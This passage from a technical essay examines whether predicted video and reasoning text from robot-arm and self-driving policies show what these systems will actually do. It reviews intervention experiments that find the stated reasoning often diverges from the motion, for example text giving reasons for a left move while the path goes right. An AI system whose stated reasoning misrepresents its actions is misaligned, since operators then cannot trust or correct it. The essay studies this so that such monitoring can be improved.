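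Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may be useful mainly in training, which gives engineers a reason to drop the one output an operator could have watched. A later paper, *iWAM* (2026), reports that Fast-WAM matches the video-then-action version in familiar settings but falls well behind on unseen tasks and environments, where an operator would most want a forecast. *iWAM* proposes to recover the benefit without generating the video, by training the network to extract the useful part of the prediction in one pass. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) raises a similar objection, that Fast-WAM loses any explicit representation of how the task should progress. It instead uses a short sequence of learned codes called future intentions, which an operator could not read without a further decoder.

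The comparison of versions shows what a policy needs in order to succeed, but not whether a policy that generates a video uses it. Testing that requires interfering with the predicted video inside one policy. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Use Imagination* with a joint model on a real two-armed robot. They ran 100 trials of each of five long tasks, including handing over a plate and packing objects.

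A variant of the joint model whose action part could not read the future latents had a larger share of its failures early on, while the arm was searching for an object or approaching it. With the latents available, the remaining failures fell more often in the stages that involve contact. A second test measured how much less often the robot completed each stage when the latents for the near, middle or distant future were disturbed. Before contact, disturbing the middle and distant frames reduced completion more than disturbing the near frames. The near frames mattered more during grasping, handing over and placing.

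So the action part of this model depends on its predicted future, and the dependence changes during the task. During the approach, the later frames, which show where the gripper is heading, influence the motion most. This suits the storeroom operator, who needs to know the target at that stage. Once the fingers are at the can, a display could fade the later frames, because they have little influence on the arm's next movement.

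The experiment is not a full intervention test. Zhu and colleagues measured a drop in performance, but damaged inputs can make a policy perform worse even if it does not follow them when they are intact. A sharper test would replace a predicted video of the gripper at the can with one of the gripper at the carton and record which object the arm takes.

If a policy predicts video only during training, switching its video part back on for the display may not show what the robot is about to do, as Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SelfWAM*. In Fast-WAM, the video part receives the current image and the instruction but never the action, so it predicts how such a task usually goes. Suppose the video and action parts have both learned that in this scene the arm goes for the can nine times in ten and for the carton otherwise, and each part starts from its own noise. When the arm is about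 to take the carton, the video will still show the can nine times in ten.

SelfWAM changes this by giving the action to the video part during training. When the robot works, the model computes only the action, which takes about as long as in Fast-WAM. If someone wants to see the consequences, the program can feed that action to the video part to generate a video. In one illustration, Pan and colleagues scaled the action, and the robot in the predicted video followed the same slow-to-fast progression as the true motion. The video is generated after the action and cannot have influenced it, but it does forecast the result of the action the model computed. The forecast may still be wrong, and the training data again consist of demonstrations. SelfWAM can also output a moving silhouette of the robot, but this adds little for an operator who can already see a ghost arm computed from the joint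 angles, because the silhouette leaves out the can.

The display could instead run an unmodified policy inside a separate world model.

### Generation time and the live display

Generating video takes far more computation than generating commands, and researchers have reduced the time this takes mostly by lowering the video's quality or leaving the video out.

| Policy | Video at run time | Time per action chunk |
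|---|---|---|
| DreamZero, before optimisation | Full | 5.7 s |
| DreamZero, four denoising steps | Full, with fewer steps | about 0.35 s |
| DreamZero-Flash | One denoising step | about 0.15 s |
| Fast-WAM, video-then-action version | Full | 0.81 s |
| Fast-WAM | None | 0.19 s |
| Efficient-WAM-RT | Coarse | 0.098 s |

These times come from different computers, so only large differences between them mean much. One DreamZero chunk covers 1.6 seconds of motion. Before optimisation, the robot had to wait 5.7 seconds for each chunk, so it would have stood still for more than three-quarters of the time. An operator would have had plenty of time to watch every video, but the robot would have been too slow to use. In the fast version, the arm keeps moving while the model computes, so part of each prediction covers time that has already passed when it arrives. A gripper moving at 20 centimetres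 per second travels three centimetres in 0.15 seconds and 16 centimetres in 0.81 seconds.

DreamZero-Flash is fast because it learns to compute a clean action from a video that is still mostly noise. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the video may be inaccurate after so few denoising steps. The robot can tolerate this, but the operator sees a poor prediction. In *Efficient-WAM*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) openly accept the same loss of video quality for speed. Their fast model, Efficient-WAM-RT, takes in the current image at 384 × 320 pixels but predicts future frames at 192 × 160, a resolution at which two containers with the same red label may be impossible to tell apart. It denoises the video for two steps, then refines the action for eight more using stored features from the unfinished video. On five real tasks it succeeded in 65 of 100 trials, against 64 for Motus, a much larger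 world action model that took over 30 times as long.

The 0.098 seconds also excludes decoding the latents into pictures, a step the robot doesn't need but a display would. That step could perhaps run on a second processor so that it doesn't hold up the arm. Showing several possible futures takes even longer. Sampling four candidates and scoring them with WISE made a run take about three and a half times as long.

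The length of the video limits how early it can warn the operator. If the storeroom gripper is again 60 centimetres from the shelf and moving at the same speed, a 1.6-second video ends when the gripper is still 28 centimetres away. At that point, straight paths to the can and the carton are only about five centimetres apart. MolmoAct's coarse path would have given the operator an earlier but rougher indication of where the gripper was heading.

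Watching also takes time. By the time a 1.6-second clip has played at normal speed, the last moment it predicts has arrived, and DreamZero produces a new clip about seven times a second. A live display would do better to show only the last predicted frame, as a still picture beside the camera image, and replace it with each new prediction. The operator could then see at a glance whether the gripper is predicted to close on the can or on the carton. Once the predicted moment arrives, a program can compare the predicted frame with the real scene, and stop the arm or replan if the scene has turned out differently.

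## Reasoning text written before the action

Reasoning text can name the object a robot is about to grasp, whereas an operator looking at a predicted video frame may have to work out whether a container with a red label is the can or the carton. Many vision-language-action models generate this text before they output an action, partly because they are built on language models and partly because engineers found that doing so improves the actions. The text they are trained on usually comes from another model or a human annotator who described a demonstration after it had ended, although the generated text reads like a person's account of their own thinking.

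### A trace for the soup can

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the format that most later work builds on, embodied chain of thought (ECoT). They took OpenVLA, which outputs seven action tokens at each step, and trained it to generate about 350 tokens, nearly all of them text, with the action at the end. The text has the same lines in the same order every time. An invented trace for the storeroom arm would look like this:

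| Line | Text | What it gives the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Put the soup can in the basket | The instruction, reworded |
| Plan | Move to the can, grasp it, move to the basket, release it | Target, including later subgoals |
| Reason for subtask | The can is not in the gripper yet | Reason |
| Subtask | Move to the can | Target, current subgoal |
| Reason for movement | The can is below the gripper and to the left | Reason |
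| Movement | Move left down | Next motion |
| Gripper | [112, 64] | Its present position in the image |
| Objects | soup can [60, 130, 84, 175], soup carton [98, 128, 122, 176] | Which object has which name |

No line of the reasoning text gives either the expected outcome, such as the can in the basket with the carton still upright, or the chance that the grasp will fail.

In the storeroom, the list of objects may be the most useful line, because a wrong label would expose a mistake early, as on a modular robot's display. In one trial by Zawalski and colleagues, the model was told to pick up a screwdriver, but it labeled a hammer as the screwdriver and the arm reached for the hammer. Zawalski and colleagues warn that reading the trace will not explain every failure, because the model could generate one plan and then deviate from it when choosing the action.

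Engineers add the text mainly because it improves performance. Over 314 trials per policy, ECoT succeeded 66% of the time with the camera at a familiar angle and 64% at an unfamiliar one. The same model without text succeeded 44% and 30% of the time, respectively. A version that reasoned only about subtasks reached 48% at both angles, so the lines about movements and positions in the image seem to help considerably.

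### Subtasks, commands and one-sentence reasons

Later models usually generate less. *π0.5* (2025), the paper on Physical Intelligence's model of that name, describes a policy that turns an instruction such as "put away the dishes" into a subtask such as "pick up the plate", and then computes the action chunk from the subtask. If *G* is the instruction, *o* the camera images and joint readings, *s* the subtask and *a* the chunk, the model is

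p(*a*, *s* | *o*, *G*) = p(*s* | *o*, *G*) × p(*a* | *o*, *s*).

The last factor leaves out *G*, so the word "can" affects the arm's action only through the subtask sentence. This nearly meets the looser standard of faithfulness that would be enough for an operator, although the action still depends directly on the images, which could outweigh the sentence.

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues) splits the same work between two networks. A high-level model receives the images and an open-ended request, and outputs a short command. A low-level VLA receives the command in place of the request. The high-level model can also add a reply for the user, such as "Ok, I will avoid pickles", which a speech program reads aloud and the system removes before passing on the command. If the reply mentioned the can while the command named the carton, the low-level VLA would receive only the command naming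 the carton. A display should therefore show the command.

Wulff and colleagues use a single model that generates a sentence, action tokens or both, depending on the question in its prompt. Its movements matched the recorded ones better when it generated both than when it generated action tokens alone. In the coarsest setting, with 10 bins per number, the cosine similarity rose from 0.006 to 0.145, still a weak match. Wulff and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the sentence agrees with the motion.

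For self-driving cars, NVIDIA's Alpamayo models generate a one-sentence "chain of causation" that names a manoeuvre and its cause. For example, the later model, Alpamayo-1.5, generated "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane". According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), an action expert then produces 64 waypoints at ten per second, which cover 6.4 seconds of driving. The sentence gives only the next motion and the reason for it, not a longer plan, which probably suits a passenger better than eight lines of text.

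### Where the training text comes from

A policy needs examples of reasoning text to learn to generate it, but robot recordings rarely contain any. Zawalski and colleagues had to produce such text for more than 2.5 million steps of human-controlled demonstrations, too many to annotate by hand, so they used other programs to generate it, which took seven days.

The lines of a trace come from different sources. An object detector supplied the boxes, and a simple program computed the movement line by comparing the arm's position at each step of the recording with its position four steps later. The label "move left" therefore describes what the arm did next. When the arm moved less than a set threshold, the label was "stop", which made up 26.9% of all labels. An operator who sees "stop" on the screen could easily think the robot has finished when it is only moving slowly.

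The reasons have a weaker basis. The researchers gave Gemini, Google's language model, the instruction, a written description of the scene and the list of movements for the whole episode. They told it that the robot had succeeded and asked it to justify every step in a way consistent with those movements. But a person had moved the arm, and nobody had recorded that person's reasons. If the demonstrator approached from the left out of habit, Gemini might write that the carton blocks the right. The policy would learn the movement and the explanation together, and would then display that explanation whenever it approached from the left. It learns to produce what an observer would say about a successful demonstration, not a report on its own computation.

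At Physical Intelligence, people labelled the recordings with subtasks by hand. They also added these labels afterwards, but the labels are safer than Gemini's reasons because they describe what happened without explaining it. For *Hi Robot*, people cut the demonstrations into skills that mostly lasted one to three seconds, such as picking up a piece of lettuce. A vision-language model then invented a request that could have led to each skill and a reply from the robot.

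One kind of training data for π0.5 reverses this order. Expert users chose subtask commands in real time, and the robot's low-level policy carried them out, so the text existed before the motion and helped to cause it. These sessions supplied only about 11% of the high-level examples for mobile robots, but the policy did significantly worse without them. From them, the model learns which command an expert would give next. A display of π0.5's subtask is thus best understood as showing the robot's current command, which can be correct even when the arm carries it out badly.

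The *Alpamayo-R1* paper criticises earlier reasoning datasets for driving. Some of their explanations are vague, like advice to be cautious, and others cite superficial causes, like sunny weather. Some refer to events that had not yet happened, because the annotator had the whole video clip. For example, a label might say that the car slowed for a pedestrian who was still hidden behind a van. The same objection applies to ECoT's training text, since Gemini received the full list of movements before it justified the first one. The Alpamayo team built its own dataset, in which each sentence ties a specific driving decision to its cause. This should make the sentences more accurate about the road, but they are still an observer's explanations of someone else's driving.

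### Routes from the text to the motion

How much the text can show about a policy's intent depends on whether it can reach the part of the model that computes the motion. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) examines this connection in several driving models. AutoVLA generates its text and then its action tokens in one sequence. The Alpamayo models pass information from the language model to an action expert. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene and then passes a single planning token to a separate planner. OmniDrive also generates text, but its planner does not receive it. The same distinction applies to the arm policies.

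| Route | Cars | Arms | What a display can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stays in the context from which the model decodes the action | AutoVLA | ECoT | The text could have influenced the motion |
| Text conditions a separate action network | Alpamayo | π0.5, Hi Robot | The same, and for the two arm policies the text also replaces the instruction |
| A planning token stands in for the text | ORION | | The text could have influenced the token |
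| No route | OmniDrive | Wulff and colleagues' version with the action first | The text may agree with the motion but cannot cause it |

Even when the text stays in the context, the action can still depend mostly on the images and the instruction, as with MolmoAct's predicted path. Only an experiment can show whether the motion follows the text. The display can accurately label the text "generated before this action", but a heading such as "why the robot is doing this" would overstate what is known.

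A separate action network can receive the text as words or through the internal state of the network that generated it. *Hi Robot*'s low-level policy receives the words, so the operator can see exactly the string that the policy gets. The high-level model has no other way to pass on its choice of target. In the Alpamayo models, the action expert draws on the internal state, which also contains information from the cameras, so the sentence on the screen is only part of what the expert receives.

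ORION's planner works from a planning token, which is a vector that a person cannot read. The same language model produces the vector and the text answers, so changing an answer could change the vector. But the vector can also carry information that is not in the text. A display of ORION's answers therefore shows the operator text that may have influenced the planner's input, but not the input itself.

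If the text has no route to the action, it has the same status as the sentences of the imagined narrator in the storeroom. Manalu and colleagues left OmniDrive out of their text-editing experiments for this reason. Training one network to produce both text and actions does not by itself create a route. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained an arm policy on examples, half with only text as the output and half with only actions. It scored only 1.9 percentage points higher than a policy trained without text. The researchers suspect that the network learned the two tasks with largely separate parameters.

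### When the text goes out of date

Generating 350 tokens slows the policy. On the same graphics card, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues' ECoT policy produced 0.3 to 0.5 actions per second, while a model of the same design that generated no reasoning text produced 3 to 4. Faster hardware and optimised software raised ECoT's rate to between 1 and 1.2 actions per second.

Designers therefore refresh the text less often than the action. Zawalski and colleagues kept the high-level lines, such as the plan and the subtask, fixed for five steps at a time. The policy ran 24% faster than with fresh text at every step. It succeeded in 72% of 25 trials, against 63% with fresh text, but that difference in success could easily be chance. *Hi Robot* recomputes its command after one second, or at once if the user speaks. In one second, a gripper moving at 20 centimetres per second travels twice the distance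 between the can and the carton.

The effect of outdated text depends on whether the text influences the robot's motion. Suppose the can slips out of the gripper just after the policy has generated "move to the basket". If the text doesn't influence the motion, the arm may already be going back for the can while the screen still shows "move to the basket". If the controller receives the text and follows it, the arm will continue to the basket with an empty gripper until the next refresh. The display would then describe the motion correctly but wrongly imply that the gripper still holds the can.

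Some lines also go out of date faster than others. The plan may stay correct for the whole task and the subtask for several seconds, but the movement line covers only four steps, and the gripper's position is wrong as soon as the arm moves. A display could show the age of each line or fade the old ones. In one ECoT variant, Zawalski and colleagues moved the object boxes earlier in the text so that the policy could keep them fixed as well, which made the policy 30–50% faster. On a screen, a fixed box would stay in its old place after someone had moved the can.

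Wulff and colleagues suggest generating a new sentence only once the robot has completed the step that the current one describes. This would give the operator a steadier display than updating on a timer, but the robot would need a reliable way to tell when a step is complete. The display would move on to the basket too early if a grasp only appeared to succeed.

Text can also change too often. *π0.5* reports that its subtask prediction is easily distracted. For example, the robot may open and close a drawer several times while putting things away. Each subtask on the screen could accurately describe the next few seconds, but the operator could not reliably predict what the robot would do over the next minute. In Bratman's terms, the robot would not be committed to any of the subtasks.

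In a car, the limit may be the passenger's reading speed. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a delay of 99 milliseconds from camera images to path, including the text. A person needs two or three seconds to read a ten-word sentence. In 2.5 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres, and a model running continuously with that delay could produce 25 new sentences. The screen would have to keep showing each sentence after the model had produced a new one, or change the sentence only when the manoeuvre changes.

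### Policies that leave the text out

Generating text slows a policy down, so engineers have looked for ways to keep the benefits of text without generating it. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues removed the text from some of the training examples, so that the policy learned to act both with and without it. On LIBERO-90, a simulated benchmark of 90 tasks, this policy succeeded 89.4% of the time without generating text, close to the 90.8% of full ECoT, and ran about three times as fast as full ECoT. Replacing the text with empty filler tokens made performance worse, which suggests that the policy benefits from learning the content and not merely from extra computation.

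On a real arm with more varied tasks, the same policy did better when it generated the text. Without the text, the arm more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. These are the mistakes the storeroom operator most needs to catch, and in this mode the operator has nothing to read.

A policy trained this way lets users turn the text on when they want it, so the robot could work quickly without text and produce it only when the operator asks. But turning on the text changes how the policy computes its action. If the arm was heading for the carton with the text off, the policy might choose the can with the text on, and the operator would never find out what the arm had been about to do. A second copy of the policy could generate the text in the background without disturbing the arm, but that text would not affect the motion.

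Once trained, π0.5 can also act without writing the subtask sentence. In household tasks, the full model did best, a version that skipped the sentence at run time came second, and a version never trained on subtasks did much worse. Fast-WAM showed a similar pattern with video, and engineers have the same reason to remove the text as to remove the video.

Another approach uses vectors instead of text as the intermediate step. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is too coarse for control because a sentence about a subtask stays the same over many action chunks and so contributes little to the choice of the next one. Their model instead generates a small set of vectors, called continuous thoughts, and uses them throughout the computation of the motion. During training, a second copy of the model must also predict the correct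 actions from the same vectors, so that they do not become usable only by the network that generates them.

The approach raised average success from 58% for π0.5 to 64% on a simulated benchmark that changes the objects, their positions, the wording or the task. When only the objects' positions changed, success rose from 26.8% to 39.3%. On two real robots, the success rate on subtasks improved by 40.4% and 26.3%. Wu and colleagues describe the vectors as shareable and verifiable, but they mean that another copy of the model can use them, not that a person can.

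A researcher could train a separate network to translate the vectors into sentences for the operator. Someone would have to write example sentences for it to learn from, which brings back the problem of observers describing demonstrations afterward. The arm would still use the vectors, so a mistranslation would change the sentence on the screen but not the motion.

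## Experiments on whether the motion follows the reasoning text

Three preprints report intervention tests on policies that generate reasoning text before they act. Song, Huai and colleagues (*More Than Meets the Eye?*, 2025) and Manalu and colleagues (October 2026) tested driving models. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (*When Reasoning Helps Action*, 2026) tested a driving model and a robot-arm policy. The results differ between policies, and two of the papers seem to contradict each other on Alpamayo-1.5.

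### Controls for an intervention test

A researcher first runs the policy normally and saves its reasoning text and its motion. She then edits the text, puts it back in the same place in the model's input, and has the policy compute the motion again from the same images and instruction. If the policy generates motion from random noise, both runs need the same noise, or the motions will differ by chance.

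Almost any edit changes the motion a little, because a neural network reacts to wording as well as to meaning. Manalu and colleagues therefore subtract the effect of a paraphrase:

effect of an edit = *D*(path after the edit, original path) − *D*(path after a paraphrase, original path).

If changing "can" to "carton" moves the gripper's path by three centimetres and a rewording that keeps the meaning moves it by one, the change of meaning accounts for two centimetres. *D* is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between corresponding points of two paths. Researchers normally use ADE to compare a predicted path with a human driver's. Here both paths come from the same model, so a larger value means that the path moved further, which may make the driving better or worse.

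| Edit | Storeroom example | What a change in the motion would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Pick up the can" for "grasp the can" | The policy reacts to wording |
| Filler | A row of dots of the same length | The policy needs real words there |
| Deletion | No text | The policy needs something there |
| Changed decision | "Grasp the carton" | The meaning matters |

Deleting the reasoning text or replacing it with filler, such as dots, helps test whether the policy uses the text's meaning. A policy that always had text during training may behave oddly without it, even if it never used the content. If dots disturb the motion as much as a changed decision does, the researcher has no evidence that the meaning affects the motion.

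The editing procedure can also change the action by itself. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* reports that putting an arm policy's own unedited text back into the model changed the first action by up to 0.024, when the largest component of the original movement was 0.092. This was probably because the procedure duplicated the markers around the text. Manalu and colleagues reduce the problem by sending the paraphrase through the same procedure as the other edits, so that the subtraction removes most of the procedure's own effect.

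*TacitVLA* (2026) describes a policy that learns to generate reasoning text. The designers mask that text from the network that produces the motion, so the robot doesn't have to wait for it. This policy would be a useful check on intervention tests, because its current text cannot affect its current action. If a test found such an effect, the result would be due to errors in the test.

### Driving models that plan well without their text

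Song and colleagues trained several versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model and removed one kind of information from each. Their dataset, DriveMind, has about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of recorded real-world driving. The full version receives camera images and, as text, the car's current state, past positions and navigation goal. It generates an analysis of the scene that ends in a driving decision, and then a path. GPT-4.1 wrote the analyses for the training data. It was given the path the human driver later took and instructed not to mention that it knew the future.

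The table gives scores out of 100 for three-second paths. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's, and the closed-loop score rates how a simulated car drives when it follows the planned path.

| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Mean distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, images and vehicle data | 92.6 | 92.4 | 0.33 m |
| No text | 92.6 | 92.6 | 0.33 m |
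| No text and no images | 92.9 | 92.5 | 0.32 m |
| Text and images, no past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 | 0.78 m |
| Text and images, no vehicle data at all | 54.6 | 79.2 | 2.26 m |

Removing the text made no difference to the scores, and neither did removing both the text and the cameras, because a car's speed and last few positions nearly determine where it will be three seconds later. Without this vehicle data, the scores fell sharply. The open-loop score fell most in hard scenes such as turns and lane changes, by 47 points, compared with 18.5 in simple scenes.

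Comparing separately trained versions does not show whether the version that generates text uses it, as with Fast-WAM and predicted video. Manalu and colleagues make this objection and say that Song's team never edited the text of a trained model. The current version of the Song paper does include such an edit. Song and colleagues replaced the driving decision in the model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model generate its path. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17.

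The open-loop score is too coarse to show whether the motion followed the edited decision. A path fails on distance only if it lies more than eight metres from the human's on average, or if it strays more than six metres at some point in over 30% of the moments tested. The edited decision could have shifted the path by a whole lane without lowering the score. The closed-loop score would detect more. A car that obeyed an inserted "stop" and stayed put would make too little progress and get zero for the scene, so the model can't have done that often. But the closed-loop score doesn't cover traffic lights, so a car that ran a red light because of the inserted decision would lose points only if something else went wrong, such as a near-collision.

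In another experiment, more directly relevant to a display, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's past positions, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and kept the images and the car's current state unchanged. The planned path switched sides along with the false history, but the text still gave correct reasons for the original direction. The text and path contradicted each other in every sample they tested. A passenger reading the text on a display would have seen sensible reasons for turning left while the car planned to go right.

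Song and colleagues also measured attention, the weights with which each new token draws on earlier ones. While the model generated its path, 27% of the attention in the last layer went to the vehicle data, 19% to the text and 2% to the images. They conclude that the path is almost disconnected from the text. But 19% is not obviously small, and an attention weight does not determine how far the path would move if the text changed.

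### Editing the stated decision in four driving models

Manalu and colleagues tested four models that other teams had released, whereas Song's team trained its own. They ran AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a dataset of annotated driving, and AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 on 349 real driving events from an NVIDIA dataset. They changed each stated decision in three ways: a language model rewrote it (for instance, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), a template negated it, or a program replaced it with a decision from another scene. For scale, they also blanked each model's camera images and measured how far its path moved. The table gives the effect of each edit, minus the effect of the paraphrase, as a percentage of the effect of blanking.

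| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Effect of blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 3.28 m |

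Deleting the reasoning text changed the motion of AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. If the researchers had tested only deletion, they would have found a clear effect and might have concluded that AutoVLA drives according to its reasoning.

Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse pattern. Deleting its reasoning text changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did, while all three changes of meaning moved the path. This makes sense if the text usually repeats what the model already gets from the cameras. Removing it then loses no information, but a contradictory sentence moves the path partway toward what it describes. Alpamayo-R1 has the same design but, according to Manalu and colleagues, lacks the final reinforcement learning stage. Its path changed when the decision was rewritten but barely changed with the other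 two changes of meaning, so that stage probably matters.

The 14–19% for Alpamayo-1.5 is relative to the effect of blanking the cameras, an extreme change that there is no reason to expect a sentence to match. It would be fairer to compare the effect with how far the path should have moved if the car had obeyed the new sentence. The largest effect was 0.64 metres on average and 2.1 metres at the end of the path. If the original decision was to pass half a metre to the left of the lane's centre and the edit changed that to half a metre to the right, the two paths would be at most a metre apart, and 0.64 metres would be most of that distance. If the edit changed "keep speed" to "stop", a car at 50 km/h that braked gently at 2 metres per second squared would end 41 metres short of its original endpoint after 6.4 seconds, and the average gap along the path would be about 14 metres.

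Manalu and colleagues pool edits to speed with edits to direction, so their averages do not separate the two. Still, if one edit in ten had changed the text from driving on to stopping, and the car had stopped, those edits alone would have produced an average shift of 1.4 metres. Unless such edits were rare, Alpamayo-1.5 only partly followed its altered text. The averages also measure only how far the path moved, so a shift in the wrong direction counts as much as one in the right direction.

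### Stated left, driven right

An operator can't see any of this from the screen, but can see whether the car's motion matches its text. Manalu and colleagues checked that too, using unedited outputs. In scenes where the text specified a move to the left or right, they looked at which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on the NVIDIA data. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended 7.06 metres apart at the median, compared with one centimetre for Alpamayo-1.5.

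Some of the contradictions in the Alpamayo figures may be cases where the car did what the text described, because the check depends on which side of its starting direction the car ends on. A car following a bend with a radius of 300 metres at 50 km/h ends about 13 metres to the side of its starting direction after 6.4 seconds. If the text is "nudge left" on a right-hand bend and the car moves a metre to the left within its lane, the path still ends 12 metres to the right, and the check records a contradiction. A car that swings left around a parked truck and then returns to its lane could end on either side.

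Bends don't fully explain the result, because if left and right nudges were spread evenly across left and right bends and the car carried them out, the "left" paths should still end a metre or two further left on average than the "right" ones. With 155 scenes and endpoints scattered over many metres, chance could hide a gap that small. Measuring each path from the centre of the lane would give a much clearer answer. Until someone does that, 71 out of 155 is weak evidence that Alpamayo-1.5 ignores its stated direction, but good evidence that a passenger can't use the word "left" to predict which side of the screen the car will head for.

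AutoVLA's wide gap suggests that its text mostly names turns and lane changes, which are easy to recognize even on a bend. The model also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the path. This could explain why its text is consistent with the motion about nine times in ten, although replacing the decision with one from another scene hardly changes the path. Someone who only watches the car would learn more from AutoVLA's text than from Alpamayo's, even though Alpamayo-1.5's text has more influence on the car's motion.

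Manalu and colleagues also changed the scene and let the model write its own text. When a model's text gave a single object, such as a stopped truck, as the reason for a manoeuvre, they marked the object in every camera frame and replaced it with background, using an image-editing program that also removes shadows and reflections. They discarded scenes where a trace of the object remained, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail light. That left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

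All three models stopped mentioning the missing object, so their text responds to what the cameras show. The path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had been nudging right around a stopped truck. After the image was edited, its text became "Nudge left due to the vehicle entering from the right", but its path stayed nearly the same. A bend in the road can't explain this mismatch, since both paths are on the same stretch of road. The team inspected every case by hand but gives no count of the mismatches, so it is unclear how common they are.

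### An arm that announces a grasp

Karnik and colleagues treat the reasoning text as something to correct. They define correctability as whether a program can detect and improve unreliable reasoning while the policy is generating it, and actionability as whether the corrections change the robot's behaviour meaningfully and in the intended direction. An operator needs both to redirect an arm by fixing its text.

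A separately trained network, TRUST, makes the corrections. It receives the camera images and the text so far and estimates the chance that the finished text will be correct. When the estimate falls too low, TRUST shifts the policy's choice of the next word towards better continuations, without changing the policy itself. A vision-language model, Claude Opus 5, judged which texts were correct.

The arm policy, DeepThinkVLA, writes a passage of text before every chunk of ten movements. The judge found errors in 43% of these passages, such as a report that the arm was holding a coffee pot when the gripper was empty. TRUST raised the share of correct statements about the grasp from 69% to 90%, and the share of correct choices of action from 69% to 86%. These corrections did not make the arm succeed more often. Over 1,509 simulated runs on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with altered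 lighting, textures and extra objects, it succeeded 78.9% of the time without corrections and 78.3% with them. The corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

To find out why, Karnik and colleagues took the 81% of passages that announced a grasp or a release and measured how the gripper's fingers moved during the next chunk. The fingers moved in the announced direction in 9.0% of cases and in the opposite direction in 14.9%. In the other 76.1%, they moved no more than two millimetres.

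The 76.1% is weaker evidence of a mismatch between text and motion than it looks, because the passage may read "grasp the can" while the gripper is still half a metre away and the fingers have no reason to move yet. A run of 120 steps has 12 chunks, and picking up one object and putting it down requires the fingers to close once and open once. A policy that followed its text perfectly would therefore keep the fingers still in about ten of the 12 chunks, although most of its passages would mention a grasp or a release. An operator watching the approach can also use "grasp the can" to identify the target, whatever the fingers do in the next ten steps.

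The cases in which the fingers did move are more informative, and in those only 37.5% of the movements matched the text. After an announced release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. The program's keyword search may explain some of these mismatches. If it counted "open the drawer" as an announcement that the gripper would open, a gripper closing on the drawer handle would count as a contradiction. The same error would occur if the text mentioned putting the can down as a later step, before the arm had picked it up. But such errors would have to be very common to make a policy that follows its text appear to contradict it more often than not.

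The team then ran the intervention test itself, replacing the text in the same 100 runs.

| Text given to the part that computes the motion | Runs that succeeded | Edited chunks with a different gripper command |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% | 0% |
| Correct text | 89% | 19.1% |
| Object names changed | 87% | 25.8% |
| "Grasp" and "release" exchanged | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
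| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success rate is distinguishable from chance, though an effect of up to about ten points could go undetected with 100 runs. Swapping "grasp" and "release" changed the gripper commands no more than removing the text did. The arm got about equally close to the object it was supposed to fetch whichever text the policy received, with differences of at most 1.3 millimetres. So, at least in these runs, the text disturbs the policy's motion but does not direct it. The share of gripper commands that differ may overstate the disturbance, because once two runs have drifted slightly apart, the same grasp a few steps later counts as a difference.

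*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* reports a different result for the same policy. Replacing the object names in the reasoning text with other names, while keeping the instruction unchanged, lowered success on LIBERO-Goal from 97.3% to 76.5%. The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene and the same objects, so the picture alone doesn't determine what the arm should do. On the benchmark's other three sets, where the scene reveals more of the task, an earlier run of the same edit lowered success by 3.2 to 6.2 points.

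The reverse edit had a larger effect. When the researchers put wrong object names into the instruction and let the policy write its text from that, the arm succeeded 11.5% of the time. When they kept the wrong instruction but supplied the correct text, success rose to 59.3%, with gains on all ten tasks. This could not have happened if the policy ignored the text. However, the researchers had predicted before the run that correct text would repair nearly all the damage, and the improvement was smaller than that.

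In five recordings of the task "turn on the stove", the edited text named something other than the stove. The arm still succeeded in the three runs where the named object was not in the scene, but failed in both runs where the text named the cream cheese, which was on the table. In one of those, the edited text ended "Turn the knob on the cream cheese", and the arm never touched the stove. Five recordings can only suggest a pattern, but this pattern would worry an operator because the soup carton in the storeroom is also within reach.

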